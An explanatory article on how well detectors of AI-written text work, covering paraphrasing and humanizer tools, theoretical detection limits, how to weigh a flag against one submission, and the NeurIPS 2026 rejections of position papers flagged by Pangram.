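When Pangram flags an abstract that a model has reworded, the flag is correct as a detection of machine wording, but it is a wrongful accusation under a rule that lets authors use a model to improve their prose. Karr and colleagues describe both readings and warn against mixing them. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the 306 reworded abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If those abstracts count as machine text, 64.4% is the true positive rate and Pangram missed 35.6%. If they count as legitimate human work, 64.4% is the false positive rate.

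Whether Pangram was right to flag the text Gemini reworded depends on the journal's rules. Karr and colleagues present the rewording in their abstract as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow, but concede in an appendix that it is closer to light rewriting than to grammar correction. A journal that permits only grammar checks could regard many of the flags as justified. But the conference EMNLP allowed reviewers in 2025 to use language models for "paraphrasing, grammatical checks and proof-reading". By that standard, Gemini's rewording would probably have been acceptable, and most of the flags would have been wrong.

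The results for polished peer reviews can be read in the same two ways.

| Rule for reviewers | Labels treated as a violation | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing allowed | "AI" | 3.1% wrongly accused | 3.4% wrongly accused |
| No use of language models | "AI" or "Mixed" | 25.3% caught | 89.5% caught |

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't enforce a rule that lets reviewers use language models only for polishing. They calculate that a 3% false positive rate could lead to 2,250 wrongful accusations at the scale of NeurIPS, but that figure assumes every reviewer polishes with a language model. If a third of them did, there would be about 750, which is still far too many to treat a classifier's label as proof.

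A total ban avoids those accusations by prohibiting polishing too, but Pangram would miss three-quarters of the offenders. GPTZero would catch most of them, but only if its "Mixed" label counted as a detection, and that label falsely flagged many more of the old admissions essays than the "AI" label did.

A detector can be trained to tolerate AI polishing, but it may wrongly flag more polished reviews if the model that polished them was not in its training data. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on their reviews, with polished reviews as a separate class. The detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews and caught at least 99.9% of reviews that a model had written or expanded. When they left Qwen-3-30B out of the training data, the detector still caught all the reviews that Qwen had written or expanded, but it also flagged 11.5% of the human reviews that Qwen had only polished.

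## Testing on paraphrased text

Language models can easily reword machine-written text, and companies sell tools called humanizers that reword it so that detectors classify it as human-written. A paraphrase roughly keeps the meaning but changes the word choices and sentence patterns that a detector has learned to recognize as typical of the language models in its training data.

### How rewording lowers a score

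The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that adds up word weights. Suppose it scores the sentence "Notably, this result underscores the crucial role of humidity." Three of these words were much more common in its machine-written training texts than in the human ones, so they have positive weights. The other words have zero weight, and the classifier adds a constant of −1.5. The numbers are invented.

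| Original word | Weight | Replacement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| notably | 1.2 | in particular | 0.1 |
| underscores | 1.4 | shows | −0.2 |
| crucial | 0.9 | important | 0.1 |
| Sum | 3.5 | | 0.0 |

The original sentence scores 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, which the sigmoid converts into a probability of 0.88. The reworded sentence scores −1.5, a probability of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first sentence but not the second, though both make the same claim about humidity. The score fell because the rewording removed the evidence of machine writing, not because any of the new words is a strong sign of a human author.

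Three substitutions would seldom change a fine-tuned detector's verdict, because the detector also responds to sentence structure and the order of ideas. A paraphrasing program can mislead it by rewriting whole sentences. Paraphrasing can also mislead zero-shot detectors, because the new words may be less predictable to the scoring model than the original ones.

The paraphraser is usually a language model itself. If it writes like the models in the detector's training data, rewording can raise the detector's score, as it did when Karr and colleagues used Gemini to reword human-written abstracts.

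### Early experiments and a search of past outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced a paraphraser called DIPPER, trained on pairs of different English translations of the same novels. Language models wrote 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, and DIPPER reworded each continuation once. The table shows how many continuations each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%, before and after the heaviest rewording.

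| Detector | Generator | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT | GPT-2 XL | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| GPTZero, 2023 version | GPT-2 XL | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | GPT-2 XL | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| Watermark | GPT-2 XL | 100% | 57.2% |

Even the mildest rewording in the study cut DetectGPT's detection rate to 28.7%. Between 88% and 95% of the most heavily reworded passages were at least as close in meaning to their originals as a typical human paraphrase, according to an automatic measure.

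Paraphrasing cut OpenAI's classifier's detection rate by about half on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations, but only from 40.5% to 38.1% on GPT-3.5's answers to questions. Most of these detectors caught so little text before paraphrasing that the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on GPT-2's continuations of news articles, before and after paraphrasing. The large version of the GPT-2 Output Detector, a trained detector built for GPT-2's text, caught 100% of the original continuations at a false positive rate of 1%. It still caught about 92% after a small paraphraser had rewritten them once. DetectGPT's AUC on the same texts fell from 0.965 to 0.598. The team suspects that trained detectors held up better partly because their training data included some of the human texts in the test.

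They also paraphrased texts up to five times in a row and asked people to rate the results. Raters gave 70% of DIPPER's paraphrases a high mark for preserving the content, and 61% of those from the fifth round. A small shift in meaning can make a correct statement in a methods section false, though it may not matter in a social media post. Earlier rewording of the same kind produced the "tortured phrases" that publishers find in some papers.

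Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence based on content rather than style. The company that runs a chatbot would store every text the chatbot produces. When someone submits a suspicious passage, a program searches the store for the text closest in content and flags the passage if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In a store of 15 million texts, this search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages based on old books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, at a false positive rate of 1%. With one million texts, the Wikipedia figure was 90.0%, and a popular chatbot would need a much larger store than either. The search also needed passages of about 50 tokens or more.

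A journal can't set up this detection method itself, because it depends on the chatbot's owner storing private conversations. The method also can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Sadasivan and colleagues found that its accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing.

Retrieval can also wrongly flag human-written text. If an author has the chatbot reword a draft, the chatbot's version goes into the store, and the author's original then matches it. Sadasivan and colleagues could produce this false match every time. A journal that allows polishing therefore couldn't tell from a match who wrote the first draft.

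### Ensembles under paraphrasing

Combining several detectors might protect against paraphrasing, since a paraphrase that gets past one may not get past the others. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, tested this with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, Binoculars, and a set of five simple text features, such as average word length and variation in sentence length. They combined the outputs with a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees.

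They ran 201 machine-written texts from the COLING-2025 competition through one commercial paraphrasing tool and added 201 human texts.

| Method | F1 before | F1 after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 | 0.196 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.099 |
| Text features | 0.721 | 0.668 | 0.053 |
| RoBERTa and Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 | 0.188 |
| Text features and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.170 |
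| Text features and RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 | 0.113 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.135 |

The combination of all three methods was best before paraphrasing, but afterwards it was no better than the five text features alone. The difference of 0.003 amounts to about one text. Adding Binoculars to another method made the drop after paraphrasing larger in every case.

In Shportko and Verbitsky's table, RoBERTa's score drops by 0.099 after paraphrasing, nearly twice the drop for the text features, although they write that RoBERTa showed almost no degradation. The scores before paraphrasing also seem to come from the full competition data, not from the same 402 texts, so the different mix of texts may explain some of each drop.

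How bad the final scores are depends on which kind of F1 they are. If they are ordinary F1 for machine-written text, the best method barely beat the 0.667 that a program would have scored by flagging all 402 texts. If they are macro-F1, which the competition used, the methods could still distinguish the two kinds of text to some extent.

### A detector trained against a paraphraser

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) built *PADBen*, a benchmark for testing detectors on paraphrased text. It contains 16,233 short human texts, mostly single sentences, along with machine-written counterparts, paraphrases of the human texts by people and by language models, and machine-written texts that a language model paraphrased once or three times. They tested 11 detectors, seven of which were general language models prompted to classify the text.

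In the table, each detector had to separate human sentences from machine-written ones, first in their original form and then after three paraphrases.

| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrased | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, original | Caught at a 1% false positive rate, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6% | 6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.58 | 0.43 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
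| GLTR | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Most of these detectors failed even on the original sentences. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and catches 1% of machine-written sentences at a 1% false positive rate, and the best of the seven prompted models had an AUC of only 0.54. Single sentences are too short for these detectors, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how much paraphrasing would hurt them on an abstract.

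RADAR is the exception, since three paraphrases left its AUC unchanged. *RADAR* (2023) describes training the detector against a paraphraser. First, a language model continues passages of human text to produce machine-written texts. The paraphraser rewords these and learns from the detector's scores which rewordings look human. The detector then trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases, with the last two both labelled as machine-written. The detector and paraphraser take turns training, so the detector keeps training on paraphrases designed to mislead its latest version.

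In the word-weight example, a detector trained this way can't rely on "underscores", because its opponent soon stops using the word. It has to learn features that remain after rewording. Shportko and Verbitsky cite an improvement of 31.64% over earlier methods.

The training made RADAR stable but not very sensitive. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 6% of PADBen's machine-written sentences, paraphrased or not. On full abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. The training also covers only the kinds of paraphrase its opponent produced, and a different tool may reword text in other ways.

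In a harder PADBen task, detectors had to tell human-written sentences from machine-written ones after a model had paraphrased both. The task matters for journals with a policy on polishing because it resembles telling an author who had a chatbot reword a draft from one who had it write the draft as well. RADAR's AUC on single sentences fell to 0.63, and its true positive rate was under 2% at a false positive rate of 1%. No detector could tell one round of paraphrasing from three.

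Zha and colleagues looked for the reason in the texts' embeddings. Human texts paraphrased by GPT-4o were closer to their originals (a distance of 0.068) than to texts GPT-4o had generated (0.214). When a smaller model paraphrased human texts ten times in a row, the texts moved away from the originals without getting any closer to machine-written text. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't simply turn human texts into typical machine text, and neither label of a two-label detector clearly fits the result.

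### Humanized abstracts and humanized reviews

Two 2026 studies tested commercial detectors on humanized scientific text and got nearly opposite results. Karr and colleagues humanized abstracts that Gemini had written or reworded, and at least 96% of them then passed as human. Saha and colleagues humanized peer reviews that language models had written from the papers under review, and Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "Mixed".

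| | Abstracts | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 |
| Length | 229 words on average after humanizing | About 350 words for a typical review in the dataset |
| What counts as caught | A score of at least 0.50 | The label "AI" or "Mixed" |
| Pangram, before humanizing | 80.6% to 86.5% | 100% |
| Pangram, after humanizing | 1.5% to 3.4% | 92.8% (44.6% "AI", 48.2% "Mixed") |
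| GPTZero, before humanizing ("AI" only for reviews) | 55.8% to 61.6% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero, after humanizing | 3.9% to 4.0% | 86.7%, all "AI" |

The ranges cover abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025.

The difference in counting explains little of this. Even if "Mixed" didn't count as a detection, Pangram would have caught 44.6% of the humanized reviews, and GPTZero labelled none of them "Mixed". Pangram's average score for the humanized recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04. Pangram 3.3 starts to report AI assistance at a score of 0.25, and with an average of 0.04, at most 16% of the abstracts can have scored that high. If version 3.2 used the same cut-off, Pangram would still have missed at least 84% of the abstracts even if reports of AI assistance counted as detections.

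The gap isn't explained either by the human text behind two-thirds of the machine versions of the abstracts, which the entirely machine-written reviews lacked. Neither detector can have flagged more than about 9% of the humanized abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article without seeing the original. This limit follows by subtraction from the flag rates that Karr and colleagues report for all the humanized machine versions together and for those that Gemini made from the abstract alone.

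Length probably has some effect, since a longer text gives the detector more evidence. But the difference between 229 and 350 words seems too small to explain the change in GPTZero's result from 4% to 87%.

The humanizer is a more likely cause. Both teams used a tool from the same company, but possibly different versions or modes, and such tools change as detectors do. Karr and colleagues tested a newer version of Pangram (3.2) than Saha and colleagues did (3.0), but it performed worse, which an improved humanizer could explain.

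GPTZero's results on text with a human source also suggest that the humanizer behaved differently in the two studies, leaving traces that GPTZero recognised as machine writing in one and almost none in the other. Humanizing raised the share of AI-polished human reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3.0% to 65.6%. When Karr and colleagues humanized original abstracts written by people, GPTZero flagged no more than 1.5% of them.

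Peer reviews also differ from abstracts in form. They often contain headings, lists and questions, and a humanizer may leave that structure unchanged. These causes can be separated only by running the same version of the tool on both kinds of text and testing the results with the same detectors. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Zero-shot detectors did worst. Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a simpler method based on average word probability detected none of the machine-written reviews after they had been humanized, although Fast-DetectGPT had detected all of them before.

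Karr and colleagues also found that the humanizer reduced the share of words with ten or more letters from 18.4% to 13.8%, and the share of words from a standard academic vocabulary list from 15.7% to 12.1%. Abstracts with more of these words had tended to get higher scores, so the change fits the word-weight example, though it doesn't prove that these words caused the misses. The rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores on the recent abstracts also fell, from 0.74 to 0.19, so a second detector would rarely have confirmed the few flags that remained.

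GPT-5 Nano, a general language model that the team asked to judge the same texts, still flagged 70% to 80% of the humanized machine versions. But it also flagged 47% of the original abstracts, which were written before ChatGPT, and this makes it useless for screening.

Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still reported the research correctly, so some of those that passed may have contained errors that a reader in the field would notice. Because some humanized abstracts passed, a low score gives an editor weak evidence of human authorship if the author had a reason to hide the use of a language model.

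### A limit on every detector

These experiments measure particular detectors, but Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit that applies to any detector that has only the text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes the setting as two lotteries, one human and one machine, that each assign a probability to every possible text. The detector sees one text and has to guess which lottery it came from.

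The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the lotteries. If *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) are the probabilities that the machine and the human lottery assign to text *x*, then

TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *H*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Suppose the machine writes "show" 80% of the time and "reveal" 20% of the time, a human does the reverse, and each text is a single word. Then TV is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

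TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two lotteries can give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are such a set. The machine lottery's probability for that set is the true positive rate, and the human lottery's is the false positive rate. So at every threshold,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

On the curve that defines the AUC, this is a ceiling that starts at height TV on the left and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The area above it is a triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1 − TV, so

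AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 = ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2.

The limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 for a TV of 0.2 and 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995 for a TV of 0.9. The inequality for the true positive rate is more useful to an editor, because it applies at a particular threshold.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most that a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible error rate on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
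| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

A detector can therefore catch 90% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1% only if the TV is at least 0.89. Even the best possible detector may have an AUC below the limit. In the example with two words, the limit is 0.92, but the best detector, which flags "show", has an AUC of 0.80.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as language models learn to imitate people more closely. They estimated that larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human text than smaller ones. They assume this trend rather than prove it, and they acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate from samples.

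Test results give a minimum for the total variation distance (TV), because TV is at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the study by Saha and colleagues, Pangram caught 98.3% of the reviews that a model had written without human input and flagged no human ones, so the TV between those two collections was around 0.98 or more. For the humanized reviews, it was still at least about 0.93. The limit therefore did not prevent detection in that study, although GPT-4o and the other generators write far better than GPT-2.

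Detectors that catch 4% of the humanized abstracts show only that the total variation distance is at least a few percent, so better detectors may be possible. The true distance could be close to that minimum, in which case no detector would work, or close to 1, in which case a detector trained on this humanizer's output might catch most of the abstracts.

Krishna and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't apply to a search of stored outputs. A chatbot's owner can compare a text with what the model wrote instead of relying on the text alone, so a perfect imitation of human style wouldn't prevent detection.

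### Whether longer texts escape the limit

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV isn't a fixed property of a language model. It depends on how much text the detector gets. If the detector sees *n* independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections is roughly

TV*ₙ* ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*),

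where *I* is larger the more the two sources differ. Unless they are identical, TV approaches 1 as *n* grows.

For example, suppose that a certain phrase pattern occurs in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones. For one sentence, TV is 0.2. For 25 independent sentences it is 0.69, and for 100 it is 0.96, because the count of sentences with the pattern becomes more and more telling. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for an AUC of *ε* is of the order of

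(1 ÷ *δ*²) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *ε*)),

where *δ* is the TV for one sample. If a paraphrase halves that distance, the detector needs about four times as much text.

Their experiments also found that longer passages are easier to detect. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 on very short passages to around 0.9 on longer ones. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but performance still improved with length. They also estimated that the AUC of the best possible detector rises from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. That estimate is probably too optimistic. In a sample of 500 human-written and 500 machine-written passages, most six-word sequences occur only once, so the two sets would hardly overlap even if the same person had written both.

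The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents the number and length of the available texts as the main difference between the two results. Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a social media account, where a detector can collect hundreds of posts. An editor usually has one manuscript, and its sentences aren't independent because they share an author, a subject and perhaps a generator and a humanizer.

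In the extreme case, this removes the benefit of length. Suppose that 60% of machine-written papers and 40% of human ones use the phrase pattern in every sentence, and the rest never use it. Checking for the pattern after the first sentence then adds no information, so TV stays at 0.2 however long the paper is.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences. They divide a text into groups, such as topics, that are independent of one another. Group *j* has *cⱼ* sentences, and *ρⱼ* measures how strongly they depend on each other, from 0 to 1. If *A* is the number of samples from the previous formula and

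*B* = (1 ÷ *δ*) × Σ (*cⱼ* − 1)*ρⱼ*,

the text needs a number of sentences of the order of *A* + *B* + √(*AB*). They conclude that detection remains possible for any *δ* above zero.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula for a single paper, because *B* grows with the paper's length. For example, with 200 sentences in one group, a *δ* of 0.2, a target AUC of 0.95, and "of the order of" treated as an equality, *A* is 75. With a weak dependence of 0.05, *B* is 50 and the total is 186, so 200 sentences are just enough. With a dependence of 0.3, *B* alone is about 299 and grows by 1.5 with every further sentence, so the paper can never be long enough. Dividing the 200 sentences into ten independent topics hardly helps, since *B* is still 285.

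The formula therefore guarantees success only if the dependence is weak compared with *δ*. This is least likely after a good paraphrase, which makes *δ* small. Nobody seems to have measured either quantity for scientific papers, so it's unknown whether a typical manuscript meets this condition. *Who Wrote This?* states that additional text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that its error rate need not approach zero.

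One measurement suggests that extra length eventually stops helping, at least for the detector Binoculars. Shportko and Verbitsky measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its scores for human and machine texts at different lengths. The divergence rose from 0.037 at 32 tokens to 0.284 at 512, but the gains levelled off somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens, or roughly 180 to 360 words. That is about the length of a long abstract, so the other 9,500 tokens of a full paper may add less evidence than one would expect from their number.

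## Acting on a flag against one submission

A detector's error rates describe large groups of texts, but an editor has to decide about one author. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in the form of odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate).

The invented journal's detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so the factor in brackets is 90. If 20% of submissions are machine-written, the odds that a given submission is machine-written are 1 to 4 before a flag and 22.5 to 1 after it. If only 1% are, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to slightly below even.

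| Machine-written share of 1,000 submissions | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged paper is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 96% |
| 5% | 45 | about 10 | 83% |
| 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

A threshold that allows more false positives makes the last case much worse. In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break its rule on AI, and a detector that catches 80% of those. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 160 submissions that broke the rule and 198 that complied. At 5%, it flags 990 that complied, so about six in seven of the flagged submissions followed the rule.

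The best commercial detectors have much lower false positive rates on unedited human text. At the 0.02% that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram on old abstracts, the bottom row of the table would have 9 correct flags and 0.2 wrong ones. But that rate covers only authors who used no AI. If the journal allows AI polishing and half of the 990 honest authors use it, a detector that flags 3% of polished texts would add about 15 wrong flags to the 9 correct ones. Saha and colleagues found a rate of about 3% for polished reviews. The false positive rate used in Bayes' rule should therefore be the rate among everyone who followed the journal's policy, which depends on what the policy allows.

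### How flags add up over a long paper

That 3% is in effect the rate for a single window. A full paper has many, and a verdict that requires flags on most of them is much harder to trigger by accident. If each of 20 windows has a 3% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* false flags is

C(20, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* windows out of 20. Adding this up from *k* = 10 to 20 gives about 1 in 12 billion.

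That reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that the windows err independently. If something in an author's style makes all 20 windows err together, the chance of ten or more false flags is 3%, the same as the chance of one on a single window. The chance also rises if only a few authors are affected. If 1% of authors get false flags on half of their windows and everyone else gets them on 2.5%, the average rate per window is still about 3%, but the chance of ten or more false flags is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170.

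Saha and colleagues say that their single-window reviews provide no evidence for or against such a correlation.

There is some evidence against strong clustering in prose that no model has written or edited. NeurIPS ran Pangram on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, held before ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged fewer than half of the windows in every paper, which puts the true rate of papers with half or more flagged below about 2%. Pangram itself reports no false positives on all available ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022, although it may have trained on some of them.

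The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues tested give a more direct clue about whether false flags are independent. Pangram labelled 1.4% of the essays from 2020 "AI" or "Mixed", and each applicant had written about five. About 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged if the errors were independent, and only 1.4% if errors always struck all of an applicant's essays together. The actual figure was 6.3%, so the errors were close to independent. The small difference could still include a few applicants with several false flags each, and the result for separate essays may not hold for consecutive passages of one paper.

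It is not known whether errors within an AI-polished paper are correlated, but there is good reason to expect some correlation. An author will often polish the whole paper with one model and one prompt, and both affect the error rate, which rose to around 20% with looser prompts. At that rate per window, the chance that ten or more of 20 windows are flagged is about 1 in 390, even if the errors are otherwise independent. To measure the correlation, someone would have to polish whole pre-ChatGPT papers, each with a single prompt, and count the flagged windows in each.

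### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

The largest known case of rejection by detector comes from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026, its chairs required the final paper to be "substantially written by human authors" and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text. Authors could use AI in the research behind the paper. They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule, which was stricter than the main conference's.

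The chairs ran Pangram 3.3.2 on the submissions with its default windows of 250 to 350 words. It flagged every window in 273 of 969 papers, or 28.2%. The chairs found this surprisingly high because Pangram had classified only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. They therefore compared the track with other collections.

| Papers | At least half of the windows flagged | All windows flagged |
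|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 (sample) | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 (sample) | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The FAccT papers resemble many position papers in style and content. If Pangram had misclassified argumentative prose as machine-written, it should have flagged the FAccT papers too.

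The chairs also worried that Pangram might flag a default window of 300 words because of a short machine-written stretch inside it, so a paper with many such windows could get a high score while following the rule. They tested shorter windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With the default windows, all ten scored 100%. With windows of about 100 words, the average score was 91%, and seven papers scored at least 90%. With windows of about 50 words, the average fell to 61.8%, and none reached 90%. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting more misses in return for a finer measurement. This lowered the share of submissions that scored at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

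They also tested which kinds of AI use Pangram would flag. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 process it in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing counted as clearly permissible under the rule. Heavy copy-editing, reorganising the argument, translation, and taking turns with the model counted as borderline. Writing the passage from a one-sentence plan or changing its claims counted as clearly impermissible. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the clearly permissible ones. When the model only completed a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less.

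The chairs then set these thresholds:

| Outcome | Score (share of windows flagged) | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this level, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected without appeal | 50% or more | The author declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |
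| Asked for evidence | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

The rejections covered 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and the requests for evidence covered 12.7%. About 123 papers scored at least 90%, but the top row includes only 77, so the others were presumably counted in the next two rows.

The 123 had until 15 June, 13 days after the announcement, to show that their use of AI had followed the rule. NeurIPS asked for a link to an online copy of the paper and its version history, with three versions marked: a draft with the paper's substance from before any AI use, the version just after the heaviest AI edits, and the submitted text. The authors had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would also consider equivalent evidence. The announcement doesn't include the number of authors who cleared themselves, because it came out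 before the deadline. That number would be a good check on the 80% threshold, which would look too low if most of the 123 had convincing histories.

### Objections to the rejections

The tests were limited for decisions as serious as rejecting a paper. If Pangram flags none of ten copy-edited passages, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, so the result can't rule out the 3% that Saha and colleagues found on reviews. The chairs mention the small sample. Their comparison with FAccT also used the default windows, while the rejections used 100-word windows. This probably matters less, because the smaller windows gave lower scores on the submissions. The 2022 FAccT authors also had not spent years reading chatbot prose, which may have influenced how people write now.

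In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects more broadly to how the company presents its evidence. Some of its case studies report only misses and others only false positives, although anyone can get either number to zero by giving every text the same label. Bender is also suspicious of a case study that reported no false positives on 25,996 student essays, since perfect results often mean that test texts leaked into the training data.

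At the false-flag rate of 0.0041% that the company reports for Pangram 4, a test of that size has about a one-in-three chance of producing no false flags, so the zero is less surprising than it sounds. It is still possible that test essays leaked into the training data, and a low error rate on school essays wouldn't show that the rate is also low on copy-edited position papers.

The use of declarations is partly circular. The chairs rejected a paper at a score of 50% if its author had declared no AI use, but an author who admitted some use was safe below 80%, unless other conditions applied. The detector's score was the chairs' only evidence that a declaration was false. An author who truthfully declared no AI use could therefore be rejected at a lower score than one who admitted some.

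There is still a case for the lower bar. Polishing with AI could innocently explain a moderately high score, but an author who denies any use can't offer that explanation. A high score is therefore more suspicious after a denial, provided that Pangram's false positive rate on unedited prose is as low as the audits suggest. The rule also required a declaration, so omitting it was itself a breach.

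The condition about an author's other papers is harder to defend when those papers were also rejected because of Pangram. If an author's style triggers false flags, it will trigger them on every paper that author writes, so a second flag adds little evidence to the first. This condition helped to reject up to 79 papers.

NeurIPS offered an appeal to the authors with weaker evidence against them but refused it, "under standard circumstances", to the other 178. The rule authors had agreed to didn't mention keeping a version history, and people who write in a text editor on their own computer may not have one. The request for drafts from before and after AI use also assumes that the author used AI, so someone who used none would have to rely on the clause about equivalent evidence.

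The chairs respond mainly that reviewers shouldn't have to work out which authors checked their AI output. They write that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who don't check it. They also argue that machine-written text is often "slick" and can depart from what the authors meant, so whoever submits it leaves others to verify it. In position papers, they see little benefit from such text to justify that extra work. They call their thresholds conservative and expect that an audit trail will be normal in future years.

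Saha and colleagues concluded that rules permitting polished reviews can't be enforced, but they think their findings need not contradict these rejections. They note that NeurIPS required a large share of windows to be flagged, used smaller windows and made extra checks, though they caution that errors within a paper may be correlated. Their judgement seems fair for the papers above 90%, but the 22 rejections at 50% depend much more on the declarations.

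### Drafts, disclosures and interviews

A detector score alone gives an accused author little to respond to. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client and learned that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw told the client that she had written it herself. She had only the flags to dispute, and she let the matter drop.

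A version history gives both sides something to examine, and an editor can combine it with the flag in the same odds calculation. In the case where 1% of submissions are machine-written, a flagged paper has a 48% chance of being machine-written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of honest authors can produce a convincing history and 5% of people who submit machine-written papers can fake one. A convincing history then lowers the chance from 48% to 7%. Failing to produce one raises it only to 68%, because many honest authors keep no drafts. An editor should therefore give a convincing history a lot of weight and a missing one much less.

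Disclosure statements are easy to collect, but authors often omit them or leave them incomplete. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three review requests within two months for papers that Munger judged to be largely or substantially machine-written. All three journals required a disclosure, but each was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, and none would act.

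More precise declaration forms might help. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest that a declaration should name the task, the tool, the stage of the work and the person who checked the result. The editor can then check whether the text fits the author's account, which is easier than working out from the text alone how somebody wrote it. They add that authors will declare less if they suspect declaring invites scrutiny, so a journal has to say in advance how it will use the declarations.

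Talking to the author instead tests whether the author understands the paper. Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), tried this in August 2026 with ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that one submission's authors withdrew it when Shah asked for a conversation, another author was too busy, and a third failed to turn up. For the other seven, Shah met the authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. He asked about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, and then about particular formulas and design choices.

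According to TMLR, most authors couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their own work. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer even the basic questions. The journal rejected all ten papers.

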